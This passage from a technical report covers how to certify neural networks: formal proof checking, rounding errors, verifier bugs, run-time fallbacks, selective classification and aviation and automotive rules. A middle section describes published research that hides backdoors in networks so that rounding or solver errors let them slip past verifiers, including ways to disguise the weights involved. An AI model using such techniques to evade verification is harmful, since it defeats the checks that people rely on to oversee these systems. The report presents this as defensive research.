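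A developer could train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the tested model may be able to distinguish them too. Failure is only weak evidence that the model can't, since another network might detect a difference that the classifier missed.

### Checking each output

For some tasks, a developer can verify each output instead of certifying the model. Mathematics is the clearest example. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, propose formal checking as a way to use language models in research despite their errors.

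Proofs are much slower to check when they are not formal. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs of all ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that the files do not use "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

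The reasons for confidence in the two releases therefore differ. A formal statement with a complete proof is certified, while confidence in an unformalised proof depends on human review and on how often similar attempts have been correct.

Lean cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If someone leaves out the word "larger" when formalising it, p = 3 works for every n, because 3 and 5 are prime. Lean would accept this one-line proof, but the conjecture would remain open. Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that uses subtraction may not mean what it appears to mean.

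A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, though not the proof. This is often far less work than checking the whole argument, but it still requires expertise. The reader should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, because an extra axiom could assume the hard part of the result without any use of "sorry". The accompanying manuscript may also claim more than the formal theorem states.

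A verified proof is also weak evidence of how reliable the model is. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of the ten August problems but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The omission does not affect the validity of the ten proofs, but it prevents anyone from estimating the model's success rate, because the published results are not a random sample of its attempts.

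The same approach works for software if someone can state exactly what the program should do and the model supplies a proof that its code does it. The checker can then reject any program without a valid proof, so a less capable model produces fewer usable programs without producing more false certificates. For medical advice or a news summary, nobody can fully specify a correct answer, so a proof could cover only narrow properties, such as the format or the absence of certain words.

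## When a proof does not hold for the deployed system

A certified region can contain failures even if the property is what the developers intended. A verifier proves the property for the function it analyses, but the deployed system may compute a slightly different function because of rounding. The verifier may also have a bug.

### Rounding

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again. As a result, a unit that computes d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can give two different answers:

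| Arithmetic | d |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1 |
| 64-bit, left to right | 1 |
| 32-bit, left to right | 0 |
| 32-bit, with the two large numbers added first | 1 |

Suppose a network's output is y = 2d − 1 and the property is y ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic, y is always 1, so the property holds. On a 32-bit machine that adds from left to right, y is always −1, so the property fails. A verifier that uses exact fractions would still prove the property, and its proof would be correct for the exact function.

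In most networks, rounding errors are far smaller than this and matter only where the output is already close to violating the property. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such places in a pretrained network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs, and found nearby inputs that contradicted the verifier's result. They also constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

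In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors in verifiers that rely on a mixed-integer programming solver. They hid a backdoor in a network, a part that changes its answers, and designed it so that the solver's numerical errors would make the verifier miss it. Verifiers that only propagate bounds, without a solver, can avoid this weakness.

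Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, attacked those verifiers too. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs that the deployed network produces. To show the difference, they added backdoors to a handwritten-digit classifier. Each backdoor contains a sum like d, whose value depends on the precision or order of the additions. When the backdoor is active, the classifier's accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

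The table shows the accuracy of one of these networks when two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, run it on different processors. The batch size is the number of images that the software processes together.

| Library and processor | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

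With the same weights and images, changing the batch size can switch the backdoor on or off because it changes the order in which the software adds numbers.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. All ten configurations caught the backdoor in the table. None caught a backdoor that responds to precision, and none caught the hardest of the three that respond to order. Four caught the remaining one, but Szász and colleagues attribute those detections to luck. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight deployment environments they tested, so missing it shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee but not a failure observed in use.

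Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce sums like these, so the attack matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Checking for very large weights would expose the simplest version of the attack, but an attacker could make all three numbers in the sum smaller and amplify the result over several layers, so that no single weight stands out.

### Bugs in verifiers

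A verifier is a large program, and a bug can make it report a false property as proven. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain known counterexamples.

The counterexamples must be hard to find, because verifiers usually start with a quick adversarial attack and skip the proof code if it succeeds. The benchmark therefore uses networks trained to give wrong answers on chosen inputs but correct and robust answers on most others, so that an attack will probably miss the planted failures. Since each planted failure is a known counterexample, a verifier that reports the property as proven must be wrong.

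A benchmark with 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence than failing it, because a bug may affect only types of layer or property that the benchmark doesn't include.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 competition

In the 2025 verification competition, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it again. Some violated the property on one machine but not on another, which Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier years. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice. Under the exact rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property in the rerun. Under the tolerant rule, a counterexample that came within 0.000001 of a violation also counted.

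| Tool | Wrong or unsupported verdicts, exact rule | Tolerant rule | Benchmark behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Indoor robots |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | |

These counts also include cases where a tool claimed that a property fails but gave no valid counterexample, so not every entry is a false proof. Each tool got credit for refuting the same number of problems under both rules, so the tolerance affected only how many "holds" verdicts the organisers marked as wrong.

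SobolBox runs the network on sampled inputs, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and treats the results as bounds. Its developer describes a "holds" verdict as "high-confidence but unsound", so in this report's terms it is a heuristic result, not a certificate.

Under the exact rule, the organisers missed most of SobolBox's mistakes. On the 1,080 safeNLP problems, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and refuted the other 647. SobolBox received credit for 795 "holds" verdicts under the exact rule, so if α,β-CROWN is right, at least 362 of them were wrong. The organisers penalised only 21 of SobolBox's verdicts on this benchmark, probably because many of the other tools' counterexamples fell just short of a violation when the organisers reran them.

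The increases for CORA and NeuralSAT probably reflect real errors too. The competition's version of SoundnessBench had 50 problems, and according to its designers, every one has a counterexample. NeuralSAT still reported 12 properties as proven and CORA 18, but neither lost points under the exact rule. NNV's increase may have a different cause. For larger networks, NNV offers a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it may have used this on CIFAR-100.

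A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. The earlier example network with two ReLU units has a minimum output of exactly 0, at the point (0, 0.5), so the property y ≥ 0 holds. But that point is within 0.000001 of a violation, so the tolerant rule would accept it as a counterexample. The increases in the table therefore cannot be read as a count of false proofs without checking each case.

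α,β-CROWN's zero does not prove that it is sound. The organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN refuted more properties than any other tool, so it provides a strong check on the others, but they provide a weaker check on it. It did find all 50 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, though its own developers contributed that benchmark. Better independent evidence comes from the 100 encoded logic puzzles with known answers, all of which it settled correctly. NeuralSAT and CORA also settled all 100, and yet both probably made errors on SoundnessBench.

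Under the new rules for 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the result for a borderline input still depends on the arithmetic of the reference software.

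### Rounding outwards

A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum d in 32-bit arithmetic, this works as follows:

1. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 lies between two representable numbers, so the verifier records the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2.
2. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives an interval from 0 to 2.

The interval contains both the exact value, 1, and the deployed value, 0. But if the verifier adds the two large numbers first, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1 and misses the deployed value. Szász and colleagues proved that outward rounding covers the deployed output if the verifier follows the deployed order of operations, with the same precision and rounding rules. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or varies between runs. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is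 NP-hard.

Outward rounding itself is fast. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, state that interval arithmetic takes only slightly longer than ordinary evaluation. They compared four ways to enclose a network's outputs while controlling numerical errors. The table shows their results for a network with four layers of 1,024 units and input intervals 0.02 wide.

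| Method | Average output width | CPU time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1,089 | 0.058 s | 0.0009 s |
| Linear function of the inputs for each unit | 1.20 | 0.092 s | 0.0046 s |
| Centre plus shared error terms for each unit | 9.35 | 0.093 s | 0.0035 s |
| Separate lower and upper functions | 124 | 11.1 s | 0.0064 s |

The best method gives intervals about 900 times narrower than plain intervals, using less than twice the CPU time. The differences in width come mainly from how well each method preserves dependencies between units, not from rounding. The comparison includes no version without rounding-error control, so it does not show how much of the CPU time that control takes.

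### Safety margins

A developer can prove a stronger property, such as y ≥ 0.01 instead of y ≥ 0. The original property then holds in the deployed system if rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01.

A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error when a computer adds n numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic without overflow, and for any order of addition, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

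For 500 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.003. Later layers may amplify the error, so the verifier has to carry it forward through the network, as it does with input intervals.

For d, the formula bounds the error at 4, although the real error is only 1. A margin of at least 4 would make it impossible to prove y ≥ 0 for the backdoored example. The region would become undecided, which is the right outcome for a system that may fail there.

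Requiring a margin makes some true properties impossible to prove. For example, the small network with a minimum of exactly 0 cannot pass with any margin. A developer might choose a smaller margin by comparing the exact and deployed outputs on test inputs, but the result would then be an estimate rather than a certificate.

### Verifying what actually runs

Compilers can combine or reorder a network's operations, so it is safest to verify the final compiled network. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Verification is much easier if that environment is deterministic, but the developer then has to fix the processor, the software version and the batch size. Changing any of these may invalidate the proof, and forcing a fixed order of operations can slow the network.

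Fixed-point arithmetic represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so adding them gives the same result in any order as long as the total does not overflow. Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its outputs, so a proof about the original network does not automatically carry over. Verifying quantised networks can also be harder in theory, as the PSPACE-hardness result shows. Running the deployed network on every input avoids both problems if the domain is small enough.

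### Checking the proof independently

A verifier can guard against bugs by writing out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the earlier two-unit network, the proof could list the two cases of the ReLU split, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂, with the formula for y and its lower bound in each.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each formula is correct and that each bound follows from the input ranges. It can do this with exact fractions. The verifier may use fast, rounded arithmetic to search for the proof, because the checker rejects any step that is not exactly right. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate.

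These proofs can be very long. If branch and bound splits a problem into a million pieces, the proof needs a derivation for each, and storing and checking them takes extra time. The check also covers only the exact function, so the developer still needs a margin or a proof about the deployed arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues cite several research efforts to produce such proofs and describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

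### A checklist for deployment

Some mismatches have nothing to do with rounding. If the proof assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the application supplies values from 0 to 255, almost every real input lies outside the certified region. Before relying on a certificate, a developer should compare the verified and deployed systems on at least these points:

| What must match | Typical mismatch | Check |
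|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone retrained the network or converted it to another format after the proof | Compare hashes of the verified and deployed files |
| Preprocessing | The application scales, crops or orders the inputs differently | Include these steps in the verified network |
| Arithmetic | The deployed network uses lower precision or adds in another order | Verify the compiled network, or prove a margin that covers the difference |
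| Hardware and software | A new processor, library version or batch size changes the outputs | Fix the configuration, and repeat the arithmetic check after any change |
| Input ranges | The sensor uses other units or produces values outside the proven ranges | Compare the ranges in the proof with the sensor's specification |

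## Acting on the boundary at run time

A certificate is useful at run time only if the system can check whether the certificate covers the current input and can switch to a fallback when it doesn't.

### Looking up the region

If the certified region is a list of boxes, the system can check exactly whether an input lies in it. On a regular grid, the system divides each coordinate of the input by the cell width and rounds down to find the cell, then reads the cell's label from a table. In the earlier map of the unit square, with cells 0.25 wide, the input (0.6, 0.3) falls in a proven cell, so the system uses the network. The input (0.2, 0.4) falls in the undecided cell, so the system uses a fallback, even though the network's output for that input meets the property.

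If the boxes have different sizes, the system can store the splits that produced them and make one comparison per split. With balanced splits, finding the right box among a million takes about 20 comparisons. For a polytope, the system checks one inequality per side. Damour and colleagues' collision-avoidance design uses this kind of lookup and falls back on the original table.

The lookup is exact for the numbers the network receives, but those numbers may differ from the true values. If a distance sensor is off by 100 feet, the intruder may be in the next box, where the requirement specifies a different advisory. The property to be proved must therefore allow for sensor error.

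A stored list of certified regions is not much help with photographs, because local robustness certificates cover tiny neighbourhoods around particular images and a new photograph almost never falls inside one. The system could compute a certificate for each new image, for example by randomised smoothing, but this would show only that small changes to the image don't change the answer. The system would still have to estimate whether the answer is right, usually from a score.

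### Answering only above a threshold

A selective classifier combines a network with a rule for when to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to choose a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target with high confidence. The developer needs a trained network, a score that ranks inputs by confidence, and m labelled images that played no part in training:

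1. Sort the images by score.
2. Take the middle image's score as the threshold. Count the images at or above it and the network's errors on them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the selective risk from these counts, as in the Clopper-Pearson method.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat until the search has tried log₂ m thresholds, rounded up.

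Each threshold is another look at the same data, so the method divides the allowed error probability equally between them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used a very simple score, the softmax response, which is the highest label probability that the network outputs. These probabilities are often poor estimates of the real chance of being right, but the method uses them only to rank images. A score that ranks images badly leads to low coverage or a limit above the target, but the limit is still valid.

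The confidence level was 99.9%, and the results were measured on separate test images. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Dataset and network | Target risk | Coverage | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
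| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The CIFAR-10 network is wrong on about 6.5% of all images, and declining to answer on roughly a fifth of the images removes most of those errors.

The error rates met every target, but the published upper limits seem too low for the stated confidence. In the first row, the reported percentages imply that the search accepted 3,911 of about 5,000 images and that the network got 31 of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv give an upper limit of 0.99%, but their formula gives about 1.5% for these counts. Even a simple 95% limit for one threshold would be 1.07%. For the ImageNet row, the formula gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. Guaranteeing the targets at 99.9% confidence would therefore require stricter thresholds or more labelled images.

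Like the coverage of conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average, and only if the labelled images come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use.

### Answering only when the data settle the question

Rivest and Sloan proposed a stricter approach in 1988, in which the system answers only if all hypotheses (candidates for the true rule) consistent with the data give the same answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed this approach further in *On the foundations of noise-free selective classification* (2010).

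Suppose a machine works up to some unknown temperature and fails above it. It worked in every test at 40 °C or below and failed in every test at 55 °C or above. Every hypothesis consistent with these tests puts the limit between 40 and 55 °C. A system that predicts whether the machine will work can therefore answer "works" up to 40 °C and "fails" from 55 °C, and declines to answer in between.

If the test temperatures are independent draws from the operating distribution, the gap shrinks quickly. With n tests, the system declines on average at most 2/(n + 1) of new inputs, or 0.2% after 999 tests.

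The system's answers are guaranteed to be correct if the machine has a single temperature limit and every test result is correct. These assumptions link untested temperatures to tested ones, just as a proven limit on how fast a network's output can change links untested inputs to tested ones. If the machine also fails below −20 °C and nobody tested it there, the system will confidently give wrong answers for those temperatures.

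With more inputs, the system can classify a new point without listing all the hypotheses. Suppose a straight line separates working conditions from failing ones on a chart of temperature and humidity. The system labels the new point "works" and tries to draw a line that fits it and all the existing data, then tries again with "fails". If only one label allows such a line, that label is the answer.

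A richer set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the true rule, but its members agree less often. If any rule is possible, then for every untested input there are two hypotheses that fit the test results but disagree on that input, so the system can only repeat its test results. Large neural networks are close to this case because they can usually fit either label for one additional image, so in practice developers rely on scores.

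### Competence scores in new domains

A score is most useful when conditions change, but its threshold comes from data collected before the change. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested how well scores work after such a change. They trained image classifiers on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and tested them on a domain left out of training, such as cartoons. They ran 2,592 experiments, combining nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 such tasks.

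Each score measures how unfamiliar an image is to the classifier. One of them, Deep-KNN, measures the distance from the network's internal values for a new image to the nearest values for training images. Müller and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of images from the familiar domains, and they call the set of accepted inputs the competence region. The region is estimated, because a low score does not prove that an answer is right.

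In one example, a classifier that had not been trained on cartoons correctly labelled all nine of the lowest-scoring cartoons but only two of the nine highest-scoring ones. The table gives median results for Deep-KNN on six datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Dataset | What is new in the test domain | Images accepted | Gain over accepting every image | Accuracy compared with familiar domains |
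|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 66% | +11 | 0 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 82% | +8 | −13 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 87% | +2 | −9 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 37% | +32 | −8 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 85% | +4 | −6 |
| SVIRO | Car interior | 28% | +4 | 0 |

Rejecting unfamiliar images improved accuracy on every dataset, but on four of the six, accuracy on the accepted images stayed well below accuracy on familiar images. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. On DomainNet, the 90% range for the last column runs from 50 points below the accuracy on familiar images to 7 points above it.

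The choice of score matters a lot in some domains. For the wildlife cameras, the softmax response accepted 85% of images but raised accuracy by only 4 points, leaving it 38 points below the familiar level. Someone who saw only the high acceptance rate would not have known that accuracy was so low. The scores based on internal values also did better when Müller and colleagues added images of classes absent from training, which made up as much as a quarter of the test set.

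Six of the nine classifiers were trained with methods designed to handle new domains. None of these six was consistently more accurate in its competence region than a classifier with ordinary training.

Müller and colleagues also tried to choose a threshold that would keep accuracy as high as on familiar images. They used familiar images to learn how the chance of an error rises with the score, then set the threshold where the predicted error rate matched the rate on those images. With a score called ViM, which also uses internal values, this worked on most tasks but often accepted few images. They describe the approach as tentative because it failed on some tasks.

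A threshold chosen only from familiar images cannot guarantee accuracy in a new domain, because the relation between score and error may change. If the developer can label a few thousand random images from the new domain, running Geifman and El-Yaniv's search on them gives a valid bound again. Until then, any accuracy figure for that domain is heuristic.

### Handing over to a fallback

An image classifier can decline to answer if a person is available to take the case. A controller has to act at every step, so it needs a fallback that can take over at once. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

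- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and needs no guarantee
- a high-assurance controller, which keeps the system stable and safe, perhaps with lower performance
- a decision module, which monitors the system's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller if they become unsafe

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares pairing a network with a fallback to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. The safety proof covers the fallback and the decision module, so the network can be any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the network. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system called Auto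 GCAS, whose fallback is a predefined roll and pull-up. This manoeuvre prevents a crash into the ground but would not get the aircraft to its destination.

Even a perfect fallback cannot help if it takes over too late. For example, the small device from the section on controllers has a deviation that grows by 10% every second. No controller can push by more than 0.3, and the device's network can recover only from deviations below 3. Suppose this network is the fallback, a faster but unproven controller normally runs the device, and the device breaks at a deviation of 5.

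If the monitor switches to the fallback at a deviation of 4, the device is already beyond recovery, although nothing has broken yet. Even with the fallback pushing back at full strength, the deviation grows from 4 to 4.1, then to 4.21, and passes the limit of 5 after eight seconds.

The monitor must also allow for the delay before the fallback takes effect. In the worst case, the unproven controller pushes outwards at full strength, so a deviation x becomes 1.1x + 0.3 after one second. The new deviation must still be below 3 when the fallback takes over.

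| Delay before the fallback acts | Monitor must switch before the deviation reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.45 |
| 2 seconds | 1.96 |
| 3 seconds | 1.51 |

If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, each limit falls by 0.1. The limits also depend on how much of the recoverable region the developer can certify. The earlier Lyapunov certificate for this device covered deviations only up to 1.98. With that certificate and a delay of one second, the monitor has to switch before the deviation reaches 1.53 instead of 2.45.

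The monitor can be less restrictive if it checks each push before the push takes effect. It calculates the next deviation and blocks the push only if that deviation would be 3 or more. The unproven controller could then operate at 2.9, as long as it pushes inwards hard enough. A blocked push never reaches the device, so the fallback always starts from a state it can recover from.

A system that looks up each input in a map of certified boxes can also switch to its fallback too late. If it switches only after an input has left the certified region, the fallback has to be safe when started from any state just outside that region.

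For cars and aircraft, the decision module usually has to predict further ahead. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a monitor that computes, during driving, a set of states the car could reach. The monitor switches to a collision-avoiding controller if that set overlaps an obstacle or the states another vehicle could reach. The calculation has to finish in time, and overestimating the reachable states makes the monitor switch more often than necessary. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the other vehicle, which could leave its predicted set by braking harder than the model allows.

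The classic design needs a fallback verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with checks at run time. A system can store the last plan that passed a safety check and follow it if a new plan fails. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

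In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version can return control to the network, and retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action. Retraining would invalidate a certificate for the network itself, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the network's behaviour.

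### The overall failure rate

If a system has no fallback for the uncertified part of its domain, the developer can combine proof and testing in a single claim. Suppose 95% of inputs in use fall in the certified region, and 3,000 independent tests from the remaining 5% show no failure. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate in that remainder is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The total failure rate is then below

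0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.1% = 0.005%

Without the proof, 3,000 tests over the whole domain would support a bound of 0.1%, 20 times the combined bound of 0.005%. If one of the 3,000 tests in the remainder had failed, the combined bound would be about 0.008%.

The proof reduces the number of tests but not always the amount of data. To get 3,000 random inputs from a region that makes up 5% of use, the developer has to collect about 60,000 inputs and discard those outside the region. The proof still saves a lot of work if most of the work is running or judging tests, for example when an expert has to examine each output, but it saves little if most of the work is collecting inputs.

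The claim becomes weaker if the developer estimates that 95% of inputs fall in the certified region by checking a random sample of logged inputs against the map. The claim then depends on two upper limits, one for the share of inputs outside the region and one for the failure rate there. Allowing each limit a 2.5% chance of error keeps the overall confidence at 95%, but raises the limit on the failure rate outside the region from 0.100% to 0.123%.

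| Evidence for the 95% | Upper limit on the share outside the region | Bound on the total failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5% | 0.0050% |
| 9,500 of 10,000 logged inputs | 5.4% | 0.0067% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.0080% |
| 95 of 100 | 11.3% | 0.0139% |
| No proof at all | 100% | 0.1000% |

The developer can avoid this loss by fixing the number of collected inputs in advance. Suppose 60,000 random inputs include 57,000 in the certified region. The network provably passes on all 57,000, so the developer tests only the other 3,000. If none fails, the sample counts as 60,000 tests without a failure, which gives a bound of 0.005% without any estimate of the share. It is still worth running the network on the 57,000 if that takes little compute, because any failure among them would reveal a flaw in the proof or its deployment.

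Sampling error is usually a smaller concern than a change in the inputs. If the certified share falls from 95% to 70% in winter, the bound rises to 0.03%, assuming the mix of inputs outside the region stays the same. But the extra 25% of inputs outside the region may be a kind the tests never included, such as snow-covered roads. The network could fail on all of them, which would raise the total failure rate above 25%.

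At least the system can detect such a change quickly. Because the lookup is exact, it can count the inputs that fall outside the certified region without knowing their correct answers. A sudden rise in this count shows that the old claim no longer applies.

The calculation also depends on the certified region being proven. ε-ProVe, for example, labels a box safe if at most 0.5% of its volume is likely to fail. If 95% of inputs fell in such boxes and were spread evenly within them, the bound would be

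0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 0.1% = 0.48%

This is almost five times the 0.1% from 3,000 tests without a map. A statistical map helps the developer find the safe parts of the domain, but it supports a strong overall claim only if its boxes have much tighter bounds.

If a trusted fallback takes over outside the certified region, the network's failures there no longer matter. As long as every handover happens in time, the total failure rate is the share of inputs outside the region multiplied by the fallback's failure rate.

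### What aviation and automotive rules ask for

Regulators and standards bodies are still writing the rules for such claims. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads this work for European aviation. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness testing, configuration control and monitoring in use. EASA also suggests that authorities ask where the domain's boundaries are, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data.

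A developer with a certified region can answer several of these questions precisely, because the precondition defines the boundary and the lookup detects inputs outside it. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on tools and methods for meeting the objectives EASA sets for concepts such as the operational design domain.

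EASA divides AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, which adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning. Consultation on the proposal closed on 12 August.

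The concept papers are guidance, and the binding rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, its requirements are not tied to any particular technology and cover matters such as transparency, human oversight and safety over a system's life cycle. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

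The industry standard for developing such systems is also unfinished. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983, which covers aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

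The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It takes this approach because no detailed list of requirements could ensure an acceptably low risk from AI, according to a passage quoted in slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument.

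The ISO document's table of contents lists sections on refining the definition of the input space, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and re-evaluating the argument periodically during operation. A combined failure rate like the one above could be quantitative evidence in such an argument. The manufacturer would still have to justify the choice of property and show that the operating distribution is realistic.

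ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for full international standards that would form a new ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies only in a limited way to civil aviation and motor vehicles, and relies on those industries' own legislation to include its requirements. The Act's obligations for high-risk AI used as a safety component in products under EU sector legislation now start on 2 August 2028.
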